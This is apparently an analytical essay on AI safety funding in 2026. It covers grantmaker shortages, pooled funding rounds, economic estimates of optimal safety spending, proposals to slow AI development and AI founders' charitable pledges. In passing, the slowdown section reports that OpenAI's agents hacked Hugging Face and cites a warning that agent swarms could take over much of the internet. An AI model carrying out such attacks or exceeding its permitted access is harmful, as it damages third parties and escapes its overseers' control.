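In September 2026, Coefficient Giving announced *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, with talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Coefficient Giving particularly wanted to reach staff at the leading AI companies, many of whom it thought could do more good by starting something of their own.

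Founders can ask Coefficient Giving for $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, or $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation. Exceptional founding teams and organisations with a strong record can ask for $20 million to over $200 million. Founders don't need a legal entity to get the smallest grants. Promising candidates submit a proposal and then have a short pitch meeting, after which Coefficient Giving aims to decide and pay quickly.

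Tailwind saves staff time by getting other people to do some of the searching. But an open call also brings in applications that somebody has to read. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every submission, automatically filters out those that are off-topic or appear to be AI-generated, and may close the call if it receives too many. It could easily miss a promising but unusual founder this way.

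The Tailwind team describes top talent as the bottleneck to progress, whereas the May post emphasized grantmakers. lukeprog agreed that founders were scarce too, but thought that grantmakers could find more of them by searching longer. Buhl, a commenter who had worked on incubating new projects, had found that starting one project oneself was usually more effective than getting others to start a couple. If that is typical, the field may lose a founder when it hires a very capable grantmaker.

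It's too early to know how Tailwind has done, because even a nine-month grant made in its launch week would run until June 2027.

### Scott Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has sometimes served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He couldn't see how Coefficient Giving's money could sit idle for lack of grantmakers when he could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on people for a month or two and gives out millions of dollars on the common-sense view that certain groups seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works and is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it's hard, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop.

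lukeprog wouldn't discuss particular groups, but he gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving likes might still need money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from anyone else is harder to get.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient Giving's funding bar.
- It only recently became able to use more, and Coefficient Giving can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
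- It is in the queue for a renewal or expansion, and nobody will have time to look at it soon.

More grantmakers would shorten the queue and allow more frequent reviews, but they wouldn't help an organisation that wants donors other than Coefficient Giving or make a weak use of money meet the funding bar. Lukeprog didn't say how many organisations fell into each group, so outsiders can't tell how much of the unfilled need his new hires would meet.

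Alexander showed that the recruitment post's claim was too strong. A funder that knows of acceptable uses for $50 million and keeps the money is choosing to wait for better ones, which may be wise but is different from being unable to spend. His list shows little more than that. At the rate Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026, $50 million would last about 18 days, and Alexander said he hadn't really thought the examples through. Julia Wise, another commenter, noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five examples, most of them within the past year.

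His argument about the Survival and Flourishing Fund leaves out the possibility that temporary recommenders do good on average but choose less well than specialists would. lukeprog knew things about some of the fund's grantees that made him pessimistic about them. He also said that, as far as he knew, almost all of its grants go to people who apply, so we can't tell from its record whether an outsider with a month to spare could find founders for organisations that don't exist yet.

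Still, the fund places money fast. Its twelve recommenders were each supposed to spend 30 hours on a round in which they recommended $63 million, or $175,000 per hour of their time. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who moves $30 million in a working year of 1,800 hours moves about $17,000 an hour. The real gap is smaller because some recommenders work much longer than they're asked to. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026), who is the recommender thezvi, writes that he would happily have seen his choices get far more money than the round had, which supports Alexander. But he also had more than 200 applications to consider, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

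By September, Alexander seemed less worried about the well-known organisations. In a list of ways to help on Astral Codex Ten, he remarked in passing that billionaires had most of the obvious things covered, and that the remaining gaps included partisan groups and candidates who can't take some kinds of institutional money. If he's right, funders with money left over will increasingly have to start new organisations, as lukeprog wanted.

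### Dollars per member of staff

The 13 funders in the table together account for $1.85 billion and 140 staff, so each staff member handles roughly $13 million.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M | 3 | $83M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40M | 1 | $40M |
| Lightcone Commons | $45M | 2 | $23M |
| Coefficient Giving | $1B | 75 | $13M |
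| Longview Philanthropy | $200M | 18 | $11M |
| Astralis Foundation | $100M | 12 | $8M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64M | 10 | $6M |
| Manifund | $8M | 2 | $4M |

Much of the variation comes from how the funders work. Lightcone Commons leaves the choosing to outside evaluators, and one $160 million grant raises Coefficient Giving's average a lot. Several of the dollar figures are also targets or upper limits. The table shows that doubling the money without adding staff would mean much larger grants or much less time on each one. It can't show whether the field has too few grantmakers, because $13 million per person could mean that people are overworked or that they are comfortably handling a few large renewals. Answering that would require knowing which proposals they turned down for lack of time, and how good those proposals were.

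In the comments, Marcus Abramovitch used a different ratio. He estimated that there were about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker looks after about three organisations, and he thought they could manage more. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the people who matter are those who would enter the field if funded. That is a fair reply for active grantmaking, though nobody knows how many such people there are, but it doesn't rebut Abramovitch's point about renewing grants to existing organisations.

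Staff numbers are growing in any case. The ten funders that appear in both the summer and November editions of Manifund's bulletin went from an estimated 108 staff to 125. Coefficient Giving accounted for only five of that increase of 17.

### Who is good enough to hire

In May, Coefficient Giving extended its application deadline because too few people had applied. By late June, it had received more than 1,500 applications for those roles, which also covered biosecurity, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted under lukeprog's article. Several commenters were angry. Someone who reads that a field is desperate for people, then spends hours applying and gets a form letter, has reason to feel misled.

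The email shows that Coefficient Giving was short of people it would accept, and that the size of the shortage depended on its own standard. The shortage could still have been real, since most of the 1,500 may have been unsuitable. Robi Rahman asked why Coefficient Giving didn't offer the job to the runner-up. lukeprog replied that runners-up often fell below the bar, and that managers' time was scarce too. Hazell had already told Alexander that the hardest people to find were experienced ones who could manage others and set strategy. An unsupervised junior grantmaker is a risk, because a judgement about a $10 million grant is harder for a manager to check than a draft paper.

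But lukeprog also named four people he had hired straight from university or graduate school, and said they had all directed a great deal of money in their first 18 months. If they spent it well, Coefficient Giving could probably lower its hiring bar somewhat. Hiring an average grantmaker who makes sound but unexciting grants may still do more good than leaving the post empty, as long as the bad grants are too small to do serious harm.

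### Ways to place money with fewer people

Funders could also investigate grants less thoroughly. Hazell wrote in June, replying to Buhl under the recruitment post, that AI safety funders were already accepting less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. Astralis Foundation is offering $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. The first application should take less than an hour, and the foundation promises a final decision within eight weeks. But legal and administrative work grows with the number of grants, whatever their size, so lowering the bar enough to fund hundreds of small projects could use up the time saved on investigations.

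Alexander has run into this limit in his own grants programme. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. Some good ideas went unfunded because there wasn't enough money, and others because he and his evaluators couldn't examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them.

Automatic top-ups would deal with the overdue reviews more directly. Coefficient Giving made $351 million of AI commitments in 2025. If it let every grantee it approved that year claim another 25% without a new investigation, it could place up to $88 million with very little staff time. Some organisations would take the money before they had managers for the extra staff, as the Chicago lab might. The top-ups would also favour groups that already have funding, and grantmakers would lose a chance to influence those groups' plans, which Coefficient Giving's staff say is how they use some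 renewals. Capping the top-ups and excluding grantees with known problems would reduce the risks.

Regranting, in which a funder gives other people budgets to spend as they see fit, avoids the central queue but is still tiny. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 40 or so people with budgets can approve between $16 million and $20 million in total. At that rate, placing Coefficient Giving's billion would take more than 2,000 people. Regrantors also tend to know the same people, so a good researcher outside their circles may find it no easier to get funding. But small budgets are a cheap way to find out who has good judgement. Peter Slattery suggested starting people on very small grants and promoting those who do well, and *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a platform where volunteers can build a public record of reviews.

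### Pooled rounds

Lightcone Commons is meant to let donors give without each hiring their own staff. Donors and evaluators each rank what they would fund, and donors can also choose which evaluators to follow (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). When two donors want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total giving. If one is giving $9 million and the other $3 million, and both want a project to get $100,000, the first pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. If only the smaller donor thinks the project should get $150,000, that donor pays the extra $50,000.

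A donor who brings a trusted evaluator can finish in two or three hours, while one picking projects alone should allow about 50. Evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours at first, then 20 to 30 every quarter. Unlike recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, these evaluators can ignore applications outside their own field, which Mowshowitz thinks will fix much of the overload.

Donors pay 2% to the evaluators and 3% to the platform on top of their grants, so a $20 million round costs them up to $1 million in fees. Applicants in the first round could also wait up to about four months for money. Applications closed on 23 August, with recommendations due around 23 October, and donors then have two months to pay. Habryka expects later waits to average about two months and hopes to move to monthly rounds.

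A more serious problem is that nobody can block a grant. If nine evaluators know that a project is harmful and a tenth doesn't, the project can still get money, though the nine can argue their case on the platform. Habryka wants this rule because it protects unusual ideas that a committee would reject. It seems to suit small research grants but not work that could damage the whole field, such as a clumsy political campaign. Mowshowitz worries instead that others may stop speaking honestly to people who control a lot of money. This hasn't happened to him at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but he intends to watch for it.

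### Whether fast grants go wrong more often

Small grants can have very large effects, as with Timaeus. Berger gives a similar example, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His organisation gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student-run side project. MATS now takes cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But funders chose both examples, and they seldom write about the small grants that failed.

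Careful funders make bad grants too. One commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, cited the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 as a reason for care with AI grants. It may be one, but the grant came from the funder with the most experience in the field, and another three months of investigation seems unlikely to have revealed what OpenAI would become.

Lightcone Commons could produce better evidence. It lets donors give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that project goes back into the person's budget. After a few rounds, one could count how many of these immediate grants the evaluators had chosen to repay and how many they had not. The evaluators would judge most projects before any results came in, so the count would measure agreement more than success.

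## The view that the need is too large for philanthropy

Some people think that making advanced AI safe will cost far more than any group of donors could give. Even if donors hired every grantmaker they wanted and funded every good proposal, they might still pay for only a small part of the work. In their view, governments and AI companies will have to pay for most of it. If they won't, the world could develop AI more slowly to give existing researchers more time.

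Part of this view concerns who ought to pay. An AI company keeps the profits from a new model, while everyone shares the risk. Economists call this kind of risk to outsiders an externality, and they often recommend taxing whoever causes it. Jones (2025) ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. If so, donors are currently paying for research that the companies should be funding.

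### How much would be enough?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP, mostly by cutting back economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones asks how much would be worth spending to reduce it. His answer depends on the value of a life, the size of the risk and how far spending lowers it.

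American government agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so that is roughly 180 years of consumption. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction in the next ten years. This is lower than the median estimates in the survey he cites, in which more than 2,500 AI researchers put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

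The effect of spending is the hardest to estimate, so Jones tries a range of values. In his baseline, half of the risk can't be removed at any price, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones solves for the level of spending at which another dollar for safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption. With the baseline numbers, that level is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. He places no value on future generations in this calculation.

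That answer seems much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. If everyone spent 1% of their income on safety for ten years, it would cost each person $560 a year, or $5,600 in total, since Jones treats income and consumption as equal. In his model, spending that tenth of a year's income lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3,000. He values the life that an average 40-year-old has left after ten years at $7.5 million, so the reduction is worth about $2,500 to that person, less than half of what the programme costs them.

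The problem appears to be a mismatch in units. The March 2025 version of the model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending, but the cost from only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. The table shows how this changes the best level of spending, with every other baseline assumption unchanged.

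| Extinction risk over ten years | Jones's answer, share of GDP a year | With ten years of costs counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | not given | 8.3% |
| 10% | not given | 15.8% |

With the costs counted in full, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is at least about 2.4%. Somebody who believes the surveyed researchers should still want to spend an enormous amount, but somebody who thinks the risk is 1% should spend nothing, unless they care about their descendants. When Jones includes the value of one future generation the size of today's population, the amount worth spending at a 1% risk goes back up to a few per cent of GDP.

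The effectiveness of spending matters as much as the size of the risk. If the risk is 5% but only a fifth of it is removable, the best level of spending falls to zero again. Researchers have been surveyed about the size of the risk, but the figures for effectiveness are Jones's guesses. The best level is zero in a third of his simulations, mainly where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. When the paper became a book chapter, Jones still concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026) reported for Stanford's business school that Jones has also said he can't name exactly the right number.

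Jones also gives a rougher formula, and this one supports the case against relying on donors even after the correction. He supposes that a 1% larger safety budget would lower the risk by a hundredth of 1% of its size, so that doubling the budget would reduce a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. He then multiplies the three inputs:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP

If that is the total for the decade, it comes to 0.18% of GDP a year. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so the United States alone would spend about $54 billion annually, 29 times what the 13 funders in Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. At that rate, Moskovitz and Tuna's $21 billion would last less than five months.

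At a 1% risk, the rough formula gives a positive answer and the corrected model doesn't, because they rest on different assumptions about how much good the first dollars do. The formula implies that a small budget does a lot of good per dollar and that returns fall steeply as spending grows. This seems plausible for a young field with cheap experiments still to run, but nobody has measured how returns change with spending.

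Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different method and get a larger estimate. They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid even a 1% risk at each of the points where AI could go wrong in their model. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But the calculation compares a world with risky AI to one where AI is certain to be safe, and nobody can currently buy that certainty. The result is therefore the most that safety could be worth, and we would still need to know how much research can reduce the risk.

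It's also hard to see how safety researchers could use $54 billion a year. Divided among the 1,400 people Abramovitch estimated were working in the field, it comes to nearly $40 million each. Most of the money would have to be spent on computing power. Society could instead give up some output, as it did during the pandemic, for example by slowing AI development.

### A third of the research budget

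The best-known proposal for how much the companies should spend is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023). In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use, a figure that doesn't come from an economic model. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Several of the most eminent researchers in AI co-wrote the paper, which *Science* published in May 2024.

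The third they propose covers more than AI safety research as funders usually define it, because it also includes ethical use, such as reducing bias. They base it on a judgement that safety deserves an effort comparable to the one that goes into making AI more capable, not on an estimate of the risk. As with any budget that rises automatically with capability, the objection is that some problems cost the same to solve however much a company spends on its models. But a fixed share is simple and would bring in a lot of money. A third of a $5.6 billion research budget would already match everything the 13 funders expect to give this year.

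OpenAI had made the closest thing to such a commitment before the paper appeared in *Science*. In 2023, it pledged its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year after that, the pledged amount would have been only 2.5% of the total three years later. OpenAI disbanded the team in the same month that *Science* published the paper.

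Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is less specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI risks. That fraction could be a tenth or a third, and it includes public communication, which few people would count as research.

A third source, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models an AI company that uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, 50% for capability research and 45% to serve customers. The 5% is an assumption in a worked example, so it isn't evidence of what any company does. Gan also notes that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Safety research is an unspecified part of that share,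 which also includes training new models.

Even a company that wanted to publish the share of its spending that goes to safety would struggle to calculate it. Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use. Some safety research also makes models more useful, including the training method behind ChatGPT that Christiano helped to invent. A company required to spend a third of its budget on safety could therefore count a lot of ordinary product work towards that third. Such a rule would need outside auditors and someone to decide which work counts as safety.

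### What governments pay

Public spending is easier to find, but it is small compared with the sums above. The British funding counted earlier, for the AI Security Institute and ARIA, totals $233 million over several years. Under Jones's rough formula, corrected for the ten years, Britain would spend about $7 billion a year.

Governments can raise money on that scale without having to persuade wealthy donors, and they can require companies to contribute. But they must be willing to do so, and a government that hopes to lead the world in AI may be reluctant to tax the industry. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that in July 2025 the White House called for public funding of alignment and control research. Like a philanthropic pledge, such a call doesn't fund research until money is allocated.

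### Slowing down instead

A company that moves computing power from capability research to safety research helps both by supporting safety work and by delaying its own next models. Gan's model provides a way to estimate the length of that delay.

At full speed, Gan's imaginary company takes 18 months to go from an AI that can replace its programmers to one that outperforms top human experts. Suppose the company adopts the one-third proposal for its research computing and leaves the share used by customers unchanged. Safety research rises from 5% of the company's computing power to about 18%, and capability research falls from 50% to about 37%. Gan assumes that research speed depends on the square root of computing power, so capability research becomes about 14% slower. The transition then takes a little under 20 months.

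On these assumptions, nearly quadrupling the computing used for safety would delay the company by less than two months. The delay would be longer if research speed depended more on computing power. Either way, the decision is the company's. A donor who wanted the same result would have to buy a comparable number of chips and persuade the company to let outsiders work on its unreleased models.

Gan's main result is less favourable to slowing down. In a scenario where catastrophe has a 75% probability at full speed, taking computing power from customers and using it for safety work early lowers the probability to 51%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. But the result depends on how much of its computing power the company uses for research. Gan finds that a company resembling the one with the 73% figure would give up less by slowing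 capability research than by taking computing power from customers. The probabilities are assumptions, so the model is better for comparing policies than for predicting what happens.

In July 2026, many of the people who build these systems signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support work with other countries on technical and political ways to control how fast automated AI development moves. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked for preparations but, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not ask anyone to change the pace yet.

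A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer that everyone slowed down but does better by continuing, whatever the others do. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI laws called on the companies to agree on a common pace.

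Amodei's September essay is the fullest argument for a slowdown from anyone who runs one of these companies. He thinks investing in risk prevention alone is no longer enough, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and could advance faster than people can understand it. The Hugging Face attack also worried him. He expects that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

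He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because there was nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

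Amodei wants outside evaluators placed inside AI companies, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation based on these ideas but still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. One proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company can't use a much stronger new model to develop the next one.

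Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated how much time such delays would gain in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In his group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has said that it will try a 14-day period, which would delay these milestones by two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks while other research continues would gain two or three days.

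These estimates are very uncertain, but they fall well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. An agency would probably have to lengthen the waiting period substantially, which his proposal would allow. Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. He expects making the risk very small to take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he wants AI research to pause while the United States negotiates an international agreement.

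An agreement like that looks difficult. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. The US and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but wouldn't slow AI development.

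A slowdown also wouldn't remove the need for money. Amodei's question about 2023 was what anyone would do with the extra time, and part of the answer is that somebody has to pay researchers to use it. But a slowdown could relieve the pressure to spend so quickly. If a proof needs 20 researchers for four years, two more years might let them finish without a rush to hire another 20.

### What donors can do about it

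Donors' money is not necessarily wasted even if the need is dozens of times larger than anything they can give. If the first dollars spent on safety do the most good, as Jones's rough formula implies, then a donation does more good when companies and governments spend too little. A donor who can't close a $50 billion gap may still be able to fund the best $1 billion of work in it.

The size of the gap should affect which grants donors choose. If a company would have paid for a project anyway, a donor who funds it mostly saves the company money. Donors have a stronger reason to fund work that companies and governments avoid, or that might persuade them to spend their own larger budgets better.

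Amodei's embedded evaluators are an example of the first kind. He names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as the sort of group that could check whether a company keeps its safety promises. An evaluator that depended on the company's money would have a reason to be lenient, so donors would be useful even if every company spent a third of its budget on safety. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Donors can pay the evaluators' salaries but can't make the companies give them more access.

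The claim that donors can move larger budgets is harder to test. The UK's Alignment Project is a reasonable test case because a government, several companies and some philanthropic funders all paid into it. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, and Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic were among its early backers. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, a fifth of the eventual £27 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The funded projects span eight countries, and grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

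So companies will pay for outside research when a public institute runs the fund. That is encouraging, because few researchers would trust a study of OpenAI's models as much if OpenAI had chosen who did it. But the British government set up the fund, and philanthropic funders were only some of its many backers, so it is weak evidence that donors persuaded anyone else to pay. At most, their early money may have made the fund look more credible to the companies that joined later.

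Public funding has also been less steady than the argument for relying on governments implies. In February, Capacity reported that a second round of grants was expected later in the year. By August, UK AISI had stated on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

Meanwhile, some of the institute's own researchers had moved to Resolution, which had a $160 million commitment from a single donor, Coefficient Giving. That was more than four times the total of about $36 million that a government and its partners had put into the Alignment Project, and it drew experienced people out of a public institute. The decision may have been right, since Resolution can pay for much more computing power than the institute's grants could, but it is the opposite of using a small private budget to enlarge a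 public one.

Redwood Research is a better example of influence. Donors paid for its early work on controlling AI agents, and the UK institute later took up the same kind of research with public money. The donors helped by showing that the research was worth doing.

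## The view that fortunes made in AI will close the gap

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is small now but may grow, because many owners of AI companies have promised part of their shares to charity. Those shares gain value when the companies build better models and sell more of them. If enough of that wealth goes to AI safety, funding for the research could grow along with AI, without a new tax or other government action.

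Anthropic shows how quickly this can happen. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Early in 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put those pledges at $37.8 billion. By November, when Anthropic listed on the stock market at about $1.5 trillion, the pledges were worth $112 billion. The $74 billion increase came from the rise in the company's value, and is about 40 times what the 13 funders in Manifund's list expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

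Some donors who worry about fast AI progress hold AI shares so that they have more to give if AI progresses fast and less if it doesn't, a strategy called mission hedging. Anthropic's founders own their shares because they started the company, but the effect on what they can give is similar. However, a share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and there are many steps between those profits and funding for a study of deceptive models.

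### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic went public at $83 a share on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The $112 billion figure comes from an Associated Press report, which WFTV also carried. It is consistent with the founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. After the listing, the seven founders together held about 1.67 billion shares, including some options, worth $139 billion at $83 each. 80% of that is $111 billion, or $113 billion if the shares they sold in the offering are included.

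Those sales may matter more than the pledge over the next year or two. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares, for roughly $280 million before tax and fees. Together they received nearly $2 billion in cash, slightly more than all 13 funders expected to give in 2026. Dario Amodei can also vote 4.6 million shares held in donor-advised funds, worth $384 million at the listing price. He has presumably given those shares away already, but a donor-advised fund can hold shares for years before giving anything to a working charity.

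A month before the listing, Anthropic itself committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). In *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, Faisal (2026) puts this at about 847 million shares, worth $70 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by half, which would first happen at $124.50 a share. If the board did add them, the fund would then hold nearly $150 billion, more than double its value at the listing price.

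Reports published after the listing don't make clear whether stockholders have approved the fund. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying a TechCrunch article, says the fund has received its shares, while the Associated Press still called it a plan. Stockholders seem unlikely to reject it, because an entity that the founders control gets 50.1% of the votes on most matters once the company lists, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public.

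Even with approval, the fund would have no deadline for giving anything away. It is a company that Anthropic owns outright, not a charity, and Anthropic says it chose that form to allow different kinds of giving. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted that Anthropic had not published detailed governance rules or a payment timetable for the fund.

Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares to charity. It adds three shares for each one given by an early employee and one for each given by a more recent hire, so a $1 million gift from an early employee becomes $4 million. About half of the staff take part, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The company has set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. From this, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about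 $23 billion and that the company would add $53 billion, at a share price of around $95.

Anthropic employees have another reason to pledge money to charity. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, they receive special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to their pledges. These shares carry votes on only a few matters, but they give employees who pledge more some extra influence over how the company is run.

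The table puts all these promises at the listing price.

| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' 80% | about 1.34 billion | $112B | Public pledge |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70B | Announced, approval unclear |
| Company match for employees' gifts | over 550 million | $46B | Shares set aside |
| Employees' own pledges | about 240 million | $20B | Estimate of what they have pledged |

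The total is about $248 billion, or a little less if the employees' figure also includes some of the founders' shares.

Very rich people often give away less than they promise, or take decades to do it. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to act with more urgency, because many of them see both great danger and great promise in what they are building. Moskovitz also set a precedent by starting his foundation around the time Facebook went public, whereas many earlier billionaires waited until they retired. Neither point guarantees that a particular founder will give, but a pledge from someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years is probably worth more than most pledges.

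### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. In October 2026, Olson valued that stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion. That estimate looks out of date, because Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Even at the March valuation, the stake would be worth about $220 billion.

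By late September, the OpenAI Foundation had committed $815 million, or 0.6% of its $130 billion stake, and had paid out roughly $200 million, or about 0.15%. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. At that rate, the Foundation would give $6.5 billion a year. New foundations often start slowly, and this one may speed up, but for now the size of its stake is a poor guide to how much it gives.

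The OpenAI Foundation has three programmes, covering health and life sciences, civil society, and "AI resilience". The AI resilience programme is the closest to AI safety research, but the Foundation describes it as support for technical solutions that maximise AI's benefits as well as minimise its risks, so it could fund much besides safety research. In June the Foundation was finalising at least $130 million for AI resilience, which is about 16% of the Foundation's September total.

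Other grants are easier to inspect. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million, the same amount as a first fund in 2025. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable, and a New York group called JustFix is exploring AI tools that could help renters facing eviction. These projects may be good uses of money, but they aren't AI safety research.

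Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September, may push for a larger share to go to safety. It is too early to tell from the grants whether he has.

### Reconstructing the $37 billion and the $40 billion

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, wrote that the value of the leading American AI companies could produce at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger later put the figure at about $40 billion. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Berger's figure is a projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and Berger compared it to four or five Gates Foundations. The agreement between the two estimates adds little evidence, because they concern the same companies and may rest on the same assumptions.

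In the autumn figures, Anthropic's $248 billion and Olson's $130 billion for the OpenAI Foundation add up to $378 billion. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, charities would get about $38 billion, enough to meet Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion. With OpenAI at its March valuation, the total would be around $470 billion, and giving away 8% a year would be enough. Ransohoff must have used other numbers because she wrote before the listing, but reaching $37 billion a year would take roughly this much wealth or a faster rate of giving.

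Giving away a tenth of a fortune each year is fast. Moskovitz and Tuna now give at close to that rate, but it took them 15 years from signing the Giving Pledge to get there. If the new donors gave 5% a year, the total would be $19 billion. If they all gave at the OpenAI Foundation's pace so far, the same fortunes would provide little more than $2 billion.

Selling the shares shouldn't be a serious obstacle in the long run. A tenth of Anthropic's promised shares is worth about $25 billion, and investors bought about $81 billion of stock in the public offering alone, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

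### How much could reach safety research

Anthropic's plans for its own fund are not very encouraging for safety researchers outside the company. It does its safety and interpretability research in-house, because that research has commercial as well as public value, and it wants the fund to do other things. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic gives the example of AI's effect on the labour market, where it has already committed $200 million. The fund could still make a large grant to an independent alignment group, but nothing announced so far suggests it will.

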